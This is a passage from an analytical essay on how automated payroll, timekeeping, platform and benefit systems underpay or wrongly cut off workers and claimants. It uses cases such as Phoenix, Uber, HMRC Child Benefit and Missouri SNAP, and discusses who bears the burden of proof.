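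Her patients, their families and doctors also often cut her lunch breaks short. Tippett (2018) estimated that rounding and automatic break deductions together could take up to 44 minutes of pay a day from a worker, or $1,382 a year. The 44 minutes match seven lost at each end of the shift plus a 30-minute break. The $1,382 matches that loss over 260 days at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, so someone on a higher wage would lose more.

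### What a missed break costs over a year

Suppose a nursing assistant earns $20 an hour and works five 8.5-hour shifts a week. The software deducts a 30-minute break from every shift, which leaves 40 paid hours. On three shifts a week she is too busy to take the break. Over 48 weeks she works through 144 breaks, or 72 hours.

At her normal rate, the 72 hours come to $1,440. But US federal law requires most employers to pay time and a half for hours beyond 40 in a week, and all 72 were beyond that limit, so the hospital owes her $2,160. If 500 staff were in her position, the hospital would save $1.08 million a year by not paying them for these hours.

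Most such programs let staff cancel the deduction, but she would have to remember to do so after exactly those shifts that were too busy for a break. The opposite setting would deduct nothing unless she clocked out for lunch. She might then sometimes forget to clock out and get paid for a break she took, but the hospital, rather than the worker, would have to find those errors.

*Automatic Break Deductions*, a warning to employers from the payroll company CTR HCM, describes a health system that agreed to pay $1.9 million in back wages and damages over missed breaks. The US Department of Labor found that the employer should have known its staff were working through their breaks.

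The same deduction can make a worker ineligible for leave. The federal Family and Medical Leave Act gives eligible workers up to 12 weeks of unpaid, job-protected leave. Among other conditions, they must have worked 1,250 hours for the employer in the past 12 months. A part-time colleague who works three of these shifts a week for 50 weeks, and never gets a break, has worked 1,275 hours, but the software records 1,200 because it leaves out 75 hours that she worked without pay. If her employer refuses her leave on that basis and she stays home for an operation, she could lose her job.

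### Amazon's leave errors

In 2020, Tara Jones, an Amazon warehouse worker in Oklahoma with a newborn, emailed the company's founder, Jeff Bezos, to say that Amazon had underpaid her by $90 out of $540. Her email led to an internal investigation, which found, according to Entrepreneur, that Amazon had been underpaying some workers on leave, including medical and disability leave, for at least a year and a half. The problem may have affected as many as 179 warehouses.

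The New York Times' *Inside Amazon's Worst Human Resources Problem*, the 2021 investigation that made the errors public, reported that Amazon had also fired workers after its attendance software wrongly marked them as no-shows. Doctors' notes disappeared in the company's databases, and employees struggled to reach the case managers handling their leave. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, blamed poorly connected systems. An attendance program with no record of an employee's approved leave can only mark the employee as absent.

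The newspaper's dozens of interviews and hundreds of pages of internal documents are strong evidence that the problem was widespread. They are weaker evidence of how many workers were affected, since 179 is a count of sites, not workers. Amazon said it was still working through the problem at the time, according to Axios' *Amazon shortchanged workers on leave* (2021).

The errors came to light through an email to the head of the company, which suggests that the ordinary channels had failed. People on leave are often ill or caring for a baby, and they aren't in the building to ask about a wrong payslip.

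Disabled employees have since complained about Amazon's partly automated process for requests to adjust their work. Chai Feldblum, a former member of the federal commission that enforces employment discrimination law, told Fortune (2025) that in a legal challenge Amazon would have to prove that an adjustment placed an unreasonable burden on it. She thought companies would inevitably use AI for such requests but said she would not let it make the final judgement.

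### Canada's Phoenix pay system

The Canadian government introduced its Phoenix pay system in 2016, after moving much of its pay work to a central office and cutting the jobs of many specialists who could have corrected mistakes. According to paNOW, Phoenix has overpaid some public servants, paid others nothing, and cost taxpayers about C$5 billion. Late paperwork can cause both overpayments and underpayments. If an employee's unpaid leave is recorded a month late, the system pays a month's salary that the employee must return. If a promotion is recorded late, the government owes the employee back pay.

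The Canadian government recovers overpayments from current and former staff. In *Human resources and pay* (2023), it says that overpayments occur in all pay systems and that it was recovering them long before Phoenix. That is true, but most payrolls don't produce debts that staff are still disputing years later. Karine Chawla, who works at the transport department, told The Canadian Press that the government still wanted C$35,000 from her for overpayments going back to 2017. She said most of this was older than the six-year limit for recovery and that the total included money she had already repaid, according to CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* (2026).

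To check such a demand, an employee has to reconstruct years of pay from the records of the system that made the error. Another public servant said she would worry for six years after her last pay that the government would demand more money.

Morrison (2026) reported that the Phoenix pay system had a backlog of 216,000 transactions on 25 February 2026, and that about 97,000 of them (45%) were more than a year old. The auditor general found limited progress and warned that time was running out, according to Global News' *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is 'limited,' auditor general finds* (2026). The government plans to start replacing Phoenix in 2027 with a system called Dayforce, under a ten-year contract worth C$350.6 million. Unresolved errors could carry over into the new records.

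In June 2025, Canadian officials assigned an AI virtual agent to clear 160,000 cases from the pay backlog over 15 months, according to The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'*. Pay advisers had spent a year training it. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes a tool that automates routine tasks so that advisers can turn to older and more complex cases. This is a sensible use, because delay is a large part of the harm. But the number of closed cases is a poor measure of success, because a wrongly closed case can leave someone unpaid or create a false debt. The government should also count the cases that employees succeed in reopening.

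### When the employer's records are missing

Wage law has a special rule that favours the worker when evidence is missing. The leading American case, *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), concerned a Michigan pottery whose roughly 1,200 workers clocked in and out. The company credited each worker with time from the next quarter hour after clocking in to the last quarter hour before clocking out. In the US Supreme Court's example, a worker clocked in at 6:46, out at 12:14, in again at 12:46 and out at 4:14. The company credited eight hours, 56 minutes less than the clock recorded.

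An appeal court had ruled against the workers because they could not prove exactly how much unpaid work they had done. The Supreme Court held that keeping records was the employer's legal duty, and that workers should not lose because the employer had neglected it. Where the records are inadequate, workers must prove that they did work without proper pay, but they need only enough evidence to support a "just and reasonable inference" about the amount. The employer must then give evidence of the precise hours or show that the inference is unreasonable. If it cannot, the court may award an approximate sum.

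Workers had to queue at the clock, so the Court did not count all the clocked time as work, but it did count the time they spent walking to their benches and preparing to start. The following year, Congress removed employers' liability for most walking time but left the rule about records in place. US regulations on family and medical leave contain a similar rule. If an employer has not kept accurate records of hours, it has to show that the worker did not reach the 1,250 hours required for leave.

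The American rule makes the employer answer the worker's evidence, but section 557C of Australia's Fair Work Act also puts the burden of persuasion on the employer. If an employer has failed to keep a required record or provide a payslip, and has no reasonable excuse, it must disprove the worker's allegation. Piper Alderman's *Grocery giants' pay practices don't check out* explains that, in practice, the court presumes the worker's account of the hours is correct unless the employer can refute it.

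In *Bakers Delight Holdings Ltd v Fair Work Ombudsman* (2025), appeal judges in the Federal Court of Australia upheld a ruling that the regulator could use the rule in section 557C to prove underpayment when it pursued a franchisor that had not employed the workers. Their employer, a bakery franchisee, had gone into liquidation and was not going to defend itself.

Another 2025 case concerned Coles and Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chains, which paid store managers all-inclusive salaries. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Records and remuneration*, the companies still had to record the managers' overtime hours and any extra payments they were due. The companies had rosters and clock times, but Justice Perram held that these were not a proper record, because someone would have to analyse them to find the overtime. He called the resulting lack of evidence "a calamity which belongs to Coles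 and not its employees", according to Cowell Clarke's *Federal Court rejects annualised salary model in favour of pay period compliance*.

The judge also rejected the companies' practice of balancing overpayments in quiet periods against shortfalls in busy ones. If a manager gets A$200 more than the legal minimum one fortnight and A$200 less the next, the employer owes A$200 for the second fortnight. Robodebt made a similar mistake by averaging people's income across fortnights.

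### When the software makes the record

These rules work best when the gap in the records is obvious, but timekeeping software can fill the gap automatically. The nursing assistant's file contains a 30-minute break for every shift of the year because the software was set to enter one, and nobody observed those breaks. A judge who sees the file may still think that the hospital kept careful records. The hospital then uses the entries to justify the pay that the same setting produced.

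Under *Anderson*, she must show that the record is wrong before the rule helps her. She could use patient notes written during supposed breaks, messages from her supervisor or testimony from colleagues. If she shows that she worked through 20 particular breaks, the court could infer a pattern for the rest. A worker whose job leaves no such evidence would struggle to show that the record is wrong.

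Courts and regulators could refuse to treat an automatic break entry as a record. The employer would then need evidence that the break took place, such as a clock-out. It should also have to keep the original clock times alongside every later change, whether made by software or by a manager, because overwriting them destroys evidence that the record is wrong. According to the Coles ruling, the employer should also have calculated the overtime, so keeping only the original times would not be enough.

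US record-keeping rules do not clearly require any of this. They date from 1987 and still refer to time cards and microfilm, as The Conversation's *How timekeeping software helps companies nickel and dime their workers* points out.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

Work platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps can control both how much a job pays and who may take it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* (2026) describes algorithmic pay-setting as established in app-based work. Workers with no promised hourly rate struggle to show they were underpaid, because there is no correct sum to compare with what the app paid.

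In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

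Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the regulator also found Uber had failed to inform drivers properly. Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing. It called the fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews.

Suspensions can also be wrong quite often. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas by the authors' organisation, Human Rights Watch. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or about 15% of everyone surveyed, said the company had later cleared them. The figures are self-reported, and some workers who were never reinstated may also have done nothing wrong.

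### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses both missing wages and automatic suspensions. It presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees have a right to the minimum wage and paid leave. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

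The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Its protection for pay is weaker. A platform may still use software to calculate pay or refuse a payment, but it must give written reasons for a refusal, and the worker can request a review and get an answer within two weeks. A driver whose app withholds €12 for a disputed trip still has to request that review.

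Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met some of the directive's requirements, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. As of 1 December, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions to take effect on 1 January 2027.

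The delay matters because a directive generally binds governments, not private companies, so a courier in Berlin cannot simply enforce it against a platform until Germany passes its own law. The data protection regulation behind the Uber fine applies directly throughout the EU, so the regulator did not have to wait for national laws. The EU's top court can fine governments that miss the deadline, but the money does not go to the workers.

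Even full implementation of the directive would leave gaps. Many riders in German food delivery work for subcontractors, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on this subcontracting. Proving that a rider is an employee helps little if the employer is a small firm that can disappear. The directive also covers only platforms, so it would not help a hospital worker whose payroll software deducts breaks.

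### US guidance on automated timekeeping

In April 2024, the US Department of Labor's bulletin *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems in the Workplace* (2024) explained how existing wage and leave laws apply to automated systems. It warned that employers could break the law by relying on these systems to track hours or decide leave requests without proper human oversight. The department has since withdrawn the bulletin. According to the department's *Field Assistance Bulletins*, it rested on an executive order on AI that the president revoked in January 2025.

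The withdrawal did not change what employers owe. The statutes still require payment for hours worked, and *Anderson* still applies. But employers and inspectors no longer have the department's guidance on applying the law to automated systems.

Using an outside payroll company does not remove the duty either. After a pay disruption at the engineering firm AtkinsRéalis, lawyers quoted in *Underpaid or overpaid workers* (Dobson, 2026) told Canadian employers that "you can't outsource responsibility or liability".

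### The employer's gain

A hospital that wrongly deducts pay for breaks keeps the money. Officials at a benefits agency do not profit personally from refusing a claim, although governments can set savings targets, as Australia did for Robodebt. This does not mean that most payroll errors are deliberate. Phoenix overpaid some people and underpaid others, which suggests a bad system rather than a plan to underpay. The employer's interest probably affects which errors it finds more than which errors it makes. Its accountants have reason to look for overpayments because they are losses, while underpayments look like lower labour costs.

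If an employer that gets caught only has to pay the missing wages, it saves money by underpaying unless regulators catch it every time. If it has to pay double, it breaks even when they catch it half the time, leaving aside legal costs and damage to its reputation. In June 2025, the US Department of Labor stopped seeking double damages in cases it settles without going to court, arguing that this would resolve disputes faster and more fairly (US Department of Labor, 2025). Workers can still claim double damages if they sue, but few can afford to hire a lawyer on their own to recover $2,160.

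Workers have some advantages over benefit claimants. They know when they worked, their colleagues may have lost pay in the same way, and a union can take up the case. Some can find another job, whereas a claimant cannot choose another benefits agency. But a worker who complains has to keep working for the employer, and may reasonably decide that a few unpaid minutes a day are not worth the risk.

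## Who has to prove what

When wage records are missing, the law often holds the employer responsible. In benefit law, the burden of proof usually depends on the stage. An applicant has to show that they meet the conditions. Once the agency is paying, it needs grounds to stop, and it has to show its grounds for claiming a debt or alleging fraud.

An applicant is asking the agency to act and knows things the agency has never recorded, such as who lives in the household. Stopping a payment overturns a decision the agency made on evidence it accepted, and by then the claimant may depend on the money. A finding of fraud also brings a penalty, so the standard of proof is often higher. In the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food assistance programme, an agency must show by clear and convincing evidence that a person broke the rules on purpose.

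Legislators can divide the burden of proof differently, and some laws let an agency suspend payments while it investigates. Renewals also make it harder to separate applying for a benefit from having one stopped, because a claimant whose award expires has to apply again and prove everything afresh, even if nothing has changed. A government that shortens awards from two years to six months makes claimants do this four times as often.

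### Four ways to reverse the burden

An agency can shift the work of proof onto claimants without any change in the law. One way is to rule by default against people who don't reply, as Michigan's MiDAS system did with accusations of fraud. The agency still has the legal burden of proof, but in practice it has to meet it only when someone replies.

Agencies can also demand old records, as happened under Robodebt. Computers keep tax and travel records for years at almost no cost, while people throw away payslips and boarding passes. An agency can therefore wait several years to ask with little disadvantage to itself, but by then the claimant may no longer have the only evidence that would answer the question.

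Staff may treat a computer record as correct until someone disproves it. How much a record proves depends on who made it and why. An airline's passenger list is good evidence that someone booked a flight, but weaker evidence that they boarded it. If the agency has no record of a return flight, the person may simply have come home by ferry.

An agency can deduct an alleged debt from someone's benefit before any hearing. A shop that says a customer owes it £500 has to sue and be ready to prove the debt. The agency doesn't have to prove anything unless the claimant appeals, and the claimant has to manage without the money in the meantime.

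### The UK's Child Benefit suspensions

In 2025, the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), did all four of these things to parents. It pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK and be responsible for a child under 16, or for an older teenager in school or training. A parent can claim for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so someone who emigrates without reporting it may keep receiving money for years.

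To find these parents, HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, which compared them with travel data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the data came mainly from passenger details that airlines supply before departure, so they included people who never travelled. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data alone could not establish where anyone lived.

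In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked each match against payroll records, which HMRC holds because it collects income tax. They dropped cases where the records showed continuing work in the UK, which removed 13% of the matches they investigated. HMRC eventually found 54% of the matches ineligible.

The full rollout began in August 2025 with three changes. HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the process, because it had no experienced staff available and thought the check too complicated for temporary staff. The Home Office search now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. Parents who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

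HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened a case and gave the parent a month to prove that they lived in the UK. Depending on the destination, it asked for evidence such as payslips, bank statements, travel bookings, and letters from a school or doctor. If the parent did not reply, HMRC ended the benefit.

Many of these parents had never left for long. Some had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin and across the land border. Others had returned by ferry or train, or had cancelled the trip. Some of the children were born after the supposed absence. In The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*, a father who worked at Tesco said he was furious at having to prove he lived in his own country when his payroll records would show it.

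By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. After a surge of phone calls, press reports and questions from MPs, it stopped opening new cases, ran a simplified payroll check on the open ones, and let parents confirm their eligibility by phone. The results as of April 2026 were:

| Outcome | Claimants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,010 | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 8,829 | 37% |
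| Cleared by the late payroll check | 5,327 | 22% |
| Still open | 628 | 3% |

HMRC later accepted that at least 14,156 of the people whose Child Benefit it had suspended, or 59%, were eligible. The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives the number as "over 8000", apparently leaving out people cleared by the payroll check.

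Both main results are uncertain. The 9,010 "ineligible" claimants include an unknown number who simply did not reply. Not replying is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Michigan, because a parent who has left the UK won't receive a letter sent to their old address, but the same is true of a parent who has moved within the UK. Some errors probably favoured claimants too. HMRC believes that accepting confirmation by phone, without documents, raised the share it found eligible, and the National Audit Office agrees that this probably lowered the standard of evidence.

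HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, since staff decided to suspend each payment. But the staff were acting on a data match that HMRC knew to be incomplete, so a rule that a human must make the decision would not have helped the parents.

HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million, so the data did help it find real overpayments. HMRC finished 93% of the enquiries about eligible claimants by the end of December, but could not tell the auditors the average time parents had waited for their money. By April it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

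HMRC apologised and promised parents a month to respond before it suspended any payments, according to The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit*. When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it opened only 50 cases a week at first. Staff again checked payroll records before writing to anyone, and the travel data now included ferries and trains. HMRC also asked parents for two documents instead of four.

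### Losing a claim on hold

Some claimants lose their benefits even though they try to respond. Mary Holmes, a 55-year-old in St. Louis, Missouri, had no car or internet access and had to renew her SNAP benefits by phone. On one call, she heard a recorded message that 468 people were ahead of her, according to ABC17 News' *Missouri sued after woman loses SNAP benefits due to long wait times* (2022). She became the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against the state, *Holmes v. Knodell*.

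SNAP applicants have to complete an interview. Federal rules normally require the agency to schedule it, but Missouri had permission to tell applicants to phone in instead. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* of May 2024 describes a phone system that played a message and ended the call if, on a busy day, the estimated wait plus two hours ran past closing time. The system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line in July 2023. It offered appointments only to callers already in the queue, so the people it turned away never heard about them.

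The department also phoned applicants, but most got only one call. Anyone who pressed 2 to say they didn't have time just then for a 20- to 30-minute interview was permanently removed from the list. After 30 days without an interview, the software automatically denied the application, whether or not the applicant had tried to get through. It denied almost 60,000 applications for this reason in 2023.

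People could not make up for a missed interview by sending in proof. The complaint filed by the National Center for Law and Economic Justice (2022), which represented the plaintiffs, alleged that applicants learned which documents to submit only after the interview. Those who missed it still had the burden of producing evidence, without any way to learn what the state required.

Judge Douglas Harpool ruled for the applicants, writing that the denials reflected the failings of the department's process, not people's eligibility (KCUR, 2024). *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026), a later study of the call centres, describes the ruling as a finding that Missouri violated the constitutional right to due process. But in its own later order, the court said that the state had broken federal SNAP law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, and the National Center for Law and Economic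 Justice reports the same in *Federal Court Orders Missouri to Take Remedial Action to Improve SNAP Program*. The difference matters because a constitutional ruling could more easily help people stuck in queues for other benefits.

Almost a year after the ruling, little had improved. In March 2025, callers to the interview line waited 50 minutes on average, and one waited more than six hours. The *Order* (2025) on remedies from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri states that the department rejected 48.22% of applications solely for lack of an interview. This is probably a share of denials, not of all applications, because the court had told the state to report the share of denials. If the state denied half of all applications, it rejected about 24% of the total for this reason, and meeting the judge's limit of 20% of the total would require only a modest improvement.

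Another part of the order does more to restore the burden of proof. The department may no longer deny an application for lack of an interview if the person made reasonable attempts to get one, for example if the phone system turned them away more than once or they waited on hold for over 15 minutes twice. The department's own phone logs record these attempts, so applicants don't have to prove that they called.

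### A queue that makes itself longer

Daw and colleagues used data from the lawsuit to study why the queue was so hard to clear. Planners often estimate call-centre staffing with a formula called Erlang-A, which assumes that callers who hang up never call back. People who need food assistance usually do call back, though shoppers may not. A long queue makes more callers hang up, and their repeat calls lengthen the queue the next day.

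The researchers' model follows people as they wait, complete an interview, hang up and call back, or return months later to renew. It also lets some callers give up for good, and counts them as people denied benefits for procedural reasons. For an overloaded call centre that has settled into a steady pattern, the model implies:

people who give up per day = λ − cμ × γ/(γ + δ)

Here λ is the number of new applicants per day, c is the number of staff, and μ is the number of successful interviews each completes per day. People already on benefits leave the programme at rate γ and come up for renewal at rate δ. The fraction is roughly the share of interviews left for new applicants after renewals.

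Suppose that 600 new people apply each day, 50 staff each complete 10 successful interviews a day, and 40% of those interviews go to new applicants. New applicants then get 200 interviews, and the other 400 people give up. Hiring 10 more staff, or completing interviews 20% faster, would reduce the number who give up to 360. Halving the frequency of renewals would raise new applicants' share of interviews to about 57% and reduce the number who give up to 314. In this invented case, asking people to prove their eligibility less often helps more than hiring.

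One Missouri centre received about 2,930 calls a day, but the model attributes only about 620 of these to new applicants. The centre had 52 staff. To bring the average wait below a minute, it would need 194 according to the model and 125 according to Erlang-A. The two methods gave nearly the same answer at two other centres. They differed most at a small centre where Erlang-A fitted the observed waits badly.

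The court data did not track repeat callers, so the researchers had to assume how many called back and how soon. The observed time to answer at the centre with 52 staff was about 118 minutes, and even the best fit missed it by an average of 27 minutes. The model is therefore better for comparing changes than for setting exact staff numbers. It also can't predict whether a particular person will get through in 30 days.

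Missouri's system refused eligible people because of a deadline and a queue. Its code contained no instruction to refuse them, so someone checking only the eligibility rules would have found nothing wrong.

### Hearings and verification in American law

*Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 decision that treated welfare as an entitlement, also set out what must happen before an agency stops it. The agency must give notice and its reasons. Recipients can appear in person, present evidence, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then base the decision on the rules and the evidence from the hearing. The Court thought written submissions were not enough because many recipients could not write well enough to make their case, a problem that a 14-page form also presents.

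Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It reasoned that these recipients were not necessarily poor and that medical reports were usually reliable. Judges now weigh the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of further safeguards, and the cost to the government. Child Benefit is not reserved for poor families either, so an American court might have allowed HMRC to suspend it before a hearing. But an error rate of 59% would have counted heavily against HMRC.

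*Goldberg* also has gaps. It protects people already on benefits, but in 1986 the Court noted that it had never extended that protection to applicants. Recipients usually have to request the hearing, which someone who never received the notice cannot do.

The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 addresses default findings more directly. If a match covered by the Act suggests that someone should lose a federal benefit, the agency generally has to verify the information independently before acting on it. It also has to tell the person what it found and give them 30 days to respond, unless another rule sets a different period. For income or assets, the agency must confirm the amount, whether the person actually had access to it, and when. Robodebt's averages could not have met the last requirement because they didn't show when people had the income.

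Under this law, an agency can act if the person affected does not respond within 30 days, but only on facts it has verified. The law has exceptions, including one Congress created in 2016 for matches run by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. A March 2025 executive order directed agencies to share more data to find waste and fraud, but only as far as existing law allowed, so it did not repeal the duty to verify.

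### Honest mistakes, faulty computers and secret code

In 2018, France introduced a "right to error". Someone who breaks a rule for the first time, or makes a mistake in the information they provide, can correct it without a penalty, either on their own initiative or when the administration asks. The protection does not cover fraud or bad faith, but the administration has to prove either one. A benefit claimant who reported take-home pay instead of pay before tax would have to repay only the overpayment.

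The French rule removes the penalty, but the claimant still owes the debt. It also does little to help when the mistake is in the government's records, because the claimant has nothing to correct.

In England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Prosecutors once had to show that a computer was working before they could rely on its records, but Parliament repealed that rule in 1999. The Post Office then prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, using records from its faulty accounting system, Horizon. The defendants needed evidence of faults to challenge the records, but the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held that evidence. Parliament quashed hundreds of these convictions in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming the presumption in criminal cases.

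The presumption that a machine was working correctly saves time when the machine is simple and reliable. Few trials need an expert to confirm that a till receipt is accurate, for example. For complex systems, courts could require the party relying on a record to disclose known faults and error logs before the presumption applies. Benefit tribunals treat evidence more flexibly than criminal courts, but staff apply much the same presumption, without a judge, when they assume that a data match is correct.

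In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency group, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had asked for the code after finding that the program was turning down some people who qualified. The government had refused, citing intellectual property and security.

Source code can show whether a program applies the law correctly, which could help everyone affected by a wrong rule. It would not have helped the British parents, whose records were missing a return journey.

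### A right to test the decision

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that people need evidence more than explanations. Someone who hears that their risk score was 0.73 still can't tell whether it was right. Stewart proposes letting people change the facts they suspect and run the system again, up to 50 times, to see if the result changes. A Robodebt claimant could have entered the same annual income twice, first spread evenly over the year and then earned entirely in the months before the claim. If only the first produced a debt, the claimant would have found the fault in two tries.

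The proposal rests partly on a set of 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the resolved cases, people with access to evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. The one win without such evidence was a California case about mass lockouts from unemployment accounts, which ended because of political pressure.

These numbers support the argument less than the gap suggests. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and judges may be readier to order disclosure in them, so access may be a sign of a strong case rather than the reason it succeeded. Stewart acknowledges this and claims no causal effect. The coding also makes strong cases more likely to appear in the group with access, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general.

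Stewart also coded every case alone, and the paper's tables give different counts, 11 and 13, of cases resolved without access. The case list records a dispute over salaries at LinkedIn as having no access, but the text describes it as a loss despite access. The data show, as expected, that people rarely win in court without evidence, but they don't show how many more would win if they had it.

Running the system again would also not reveal a false record. The British parents needed to see the travel entry HMRC relied on. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives or regulators, because open access might help people evade the checks. A right to see the input data carries less of this risk, since a parent who learns that HMRC has no record of a return flight can explain the gap but can't easily add a false job to the payroll files.

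### Who can get the evidence more cheaply

One way to divide the work is to give each task to whoever can find the evidence more easily. HMRC could look up a parent's wages in a system it already ran. The parent would have to collect statements and letters, perhaps taking time off work to do it.

Suppose a payroll check costs HMRC £5 and answering its letter takes a parent three hours, valued at £12 an hour. Checking all 23,794 cases would cost about £119,000. It would save the 5,327 parents the check cleared about £192,000 worth of time in total, though it would not help most of the others. These figures leave out the suspended payments and HMRC's cost of handling the calls.

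Agencies have other advantages. They know why they flagged a case, while a parent told only that she may have left the country doesn't know which trip to explain. They choose when to ask questions, and in many systems they can require an employer or bank to answer, which claimants can't do.

Claimants know things that no database contains, such as whether a former partner has moved back in or, for a self-employed cleaner, who paid her in cash. If agencies had to establish all such facts without asking, they would need to search bank accounts and watch people's homes, and most claimants would rather answer a question. Fairness is also an argument for questioning only some claimants. HMRC's alternative was to ask all Child Benefit claimants to confirm their eligibility regularly, and it thought enquiries to fewer than 1% of them would be less of a burden.

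People can know a fact without being able to prove it. A parent can say in ten seconds that she came home by ferry but may need hours to find the ticket. Requiring the ticket stops some dishonest claims, but it also causes some honest people to lose valid ones. An agency can use its own records to reduce the number of people it must either trust or ask for proof.

The agency also has less reason to look for evidence that would clear the claimant. Telling it to search is not enough if it can search badly and still win. The House of Lords dealt with this in *Kerr*, the case about a brother's funeral, by ruling against the department on a point it could have checked but had not. A similar rule for data matching would let an agency ask claimants about their own lives, but only after it had checked the records available to it and told them what it had found.

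Some facts will remain unknown even then. If HMRC asks about a flight from five years ago and neither side can establish when the parent came home, the parent should get the benefit of the doubt, because HMRC is trying to stop the payment and chose when to ask. Some parents who were abroad would keep money they were not entitled to. HMRC could reduce that loss by asking sooner, while parents still have their tickets.

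## How the two errors are weighed

Whether HMRC does less harm by giving parents the benefit of the doubt or by stopping their payments depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it causes.

### The break-even point

Suppose an agency suspects that a claimant is not entitled to a payment and must decide, on the evidence it has, whether to stop it. Let r be the probability that the claimant is not entitled, A the loss from an error against the claimant, and F the loss from an error in the claimant's favour.

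If the agency stops the payment, it makes an error only if the claimant was entitled, so the expected cost is (1 − r) × A. If it keeps paying, it makes an error only if the claimant was not entitled, so the expected cost is r × F. Stopping the payment is the cheaper choice when

(1 − r) × A < r × F, or equivalently r > A/(A + F).

If wrongly stopping a payment is as harmful as wrongly continuing it, the agency should stop the payment when it is more than 50% sure that the claimant is not entitled. If wrongly stopping it is four times as harmful, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

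Either error leaves the same sum of money with the wrong party, but A is usually larger because a government can absorb the loss more easily than a claimant can. Nobody can calculate the exact ratio, and four to one is only an illustration.

In the base-rate example from the Dutch case, 27% of the people the model flagged were committing fraud. Stopping payments on such a flag would make sense only if the harm of cutting off an honest family (A) were less than about 37% of the harm of paying a dishonest one (F).

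### The payer's own costs

An agency bears little of the harm it does to claimants. Suppose an improper payment costs it 1,000, a wrongful refusal costs it 200 in staff time only if the claimant appeals, and one in ten wrongly refused claimants appeals. (Paying the benefit after a successful appeal adds no cost, because the agency already owed the money.) To the agency, A is then only 20 on average, and the threshold is 20/1,020, or about 2%. The agency therefore saves money by refusing a group of claimants even when 97 in 100 are entitled.

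The agency could also check the facts before deciding. Suppose a check costs 20 and always gives the right answer. The table shows the expected cost of each choice when r is 27%, first with A at 4,000 and then with only the agency's own costs.

| Choice | Cost with the harm to claimants included | Cost to the agency alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the payment | 2,920 | 14.60 |
| Keep paying | 270 | 270 |
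| Check first | 20 | 20 |

Checking is by far the best choice when the harm to claimants counts. For the agency alone, it costs slightly more than refusing everyone.

Making appeals easier would help, but not enough. If every wrongly refused claimant appealed, the agency's threshold would rise only to about 17%. To raise it to 80%, each wrongful refusal would have to cost the agency 4,000, or 40,000 per appeal if only one in ten appealed. Most officials don't make this calculation, and many try hard to pay people correctly. But a manager who looks only at the agency's budget will push them towards refusal.

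### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses one value of A for everyone, although a suspended payment may be a nuisance to someone with savings and leave someone else without food. Suppose an error costs nine out of ten claimants 1,000 each and the other 31,000. If F is 1,000, the average cost of 4,000 gives a threshold of 80%. Separate thresholds would be 50% for the nine and about 97% for the tenth, so using the average gives too little protection to the person with the most to lose.

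It also leaves out how people respond. If an agency is known to keep paying despite strong suspicions, more people may lie to it, which makes leniency more expensive. False accusations can add to the harm of severity by discouraging eligible people from claiming at all. Both effects are hard to measure.

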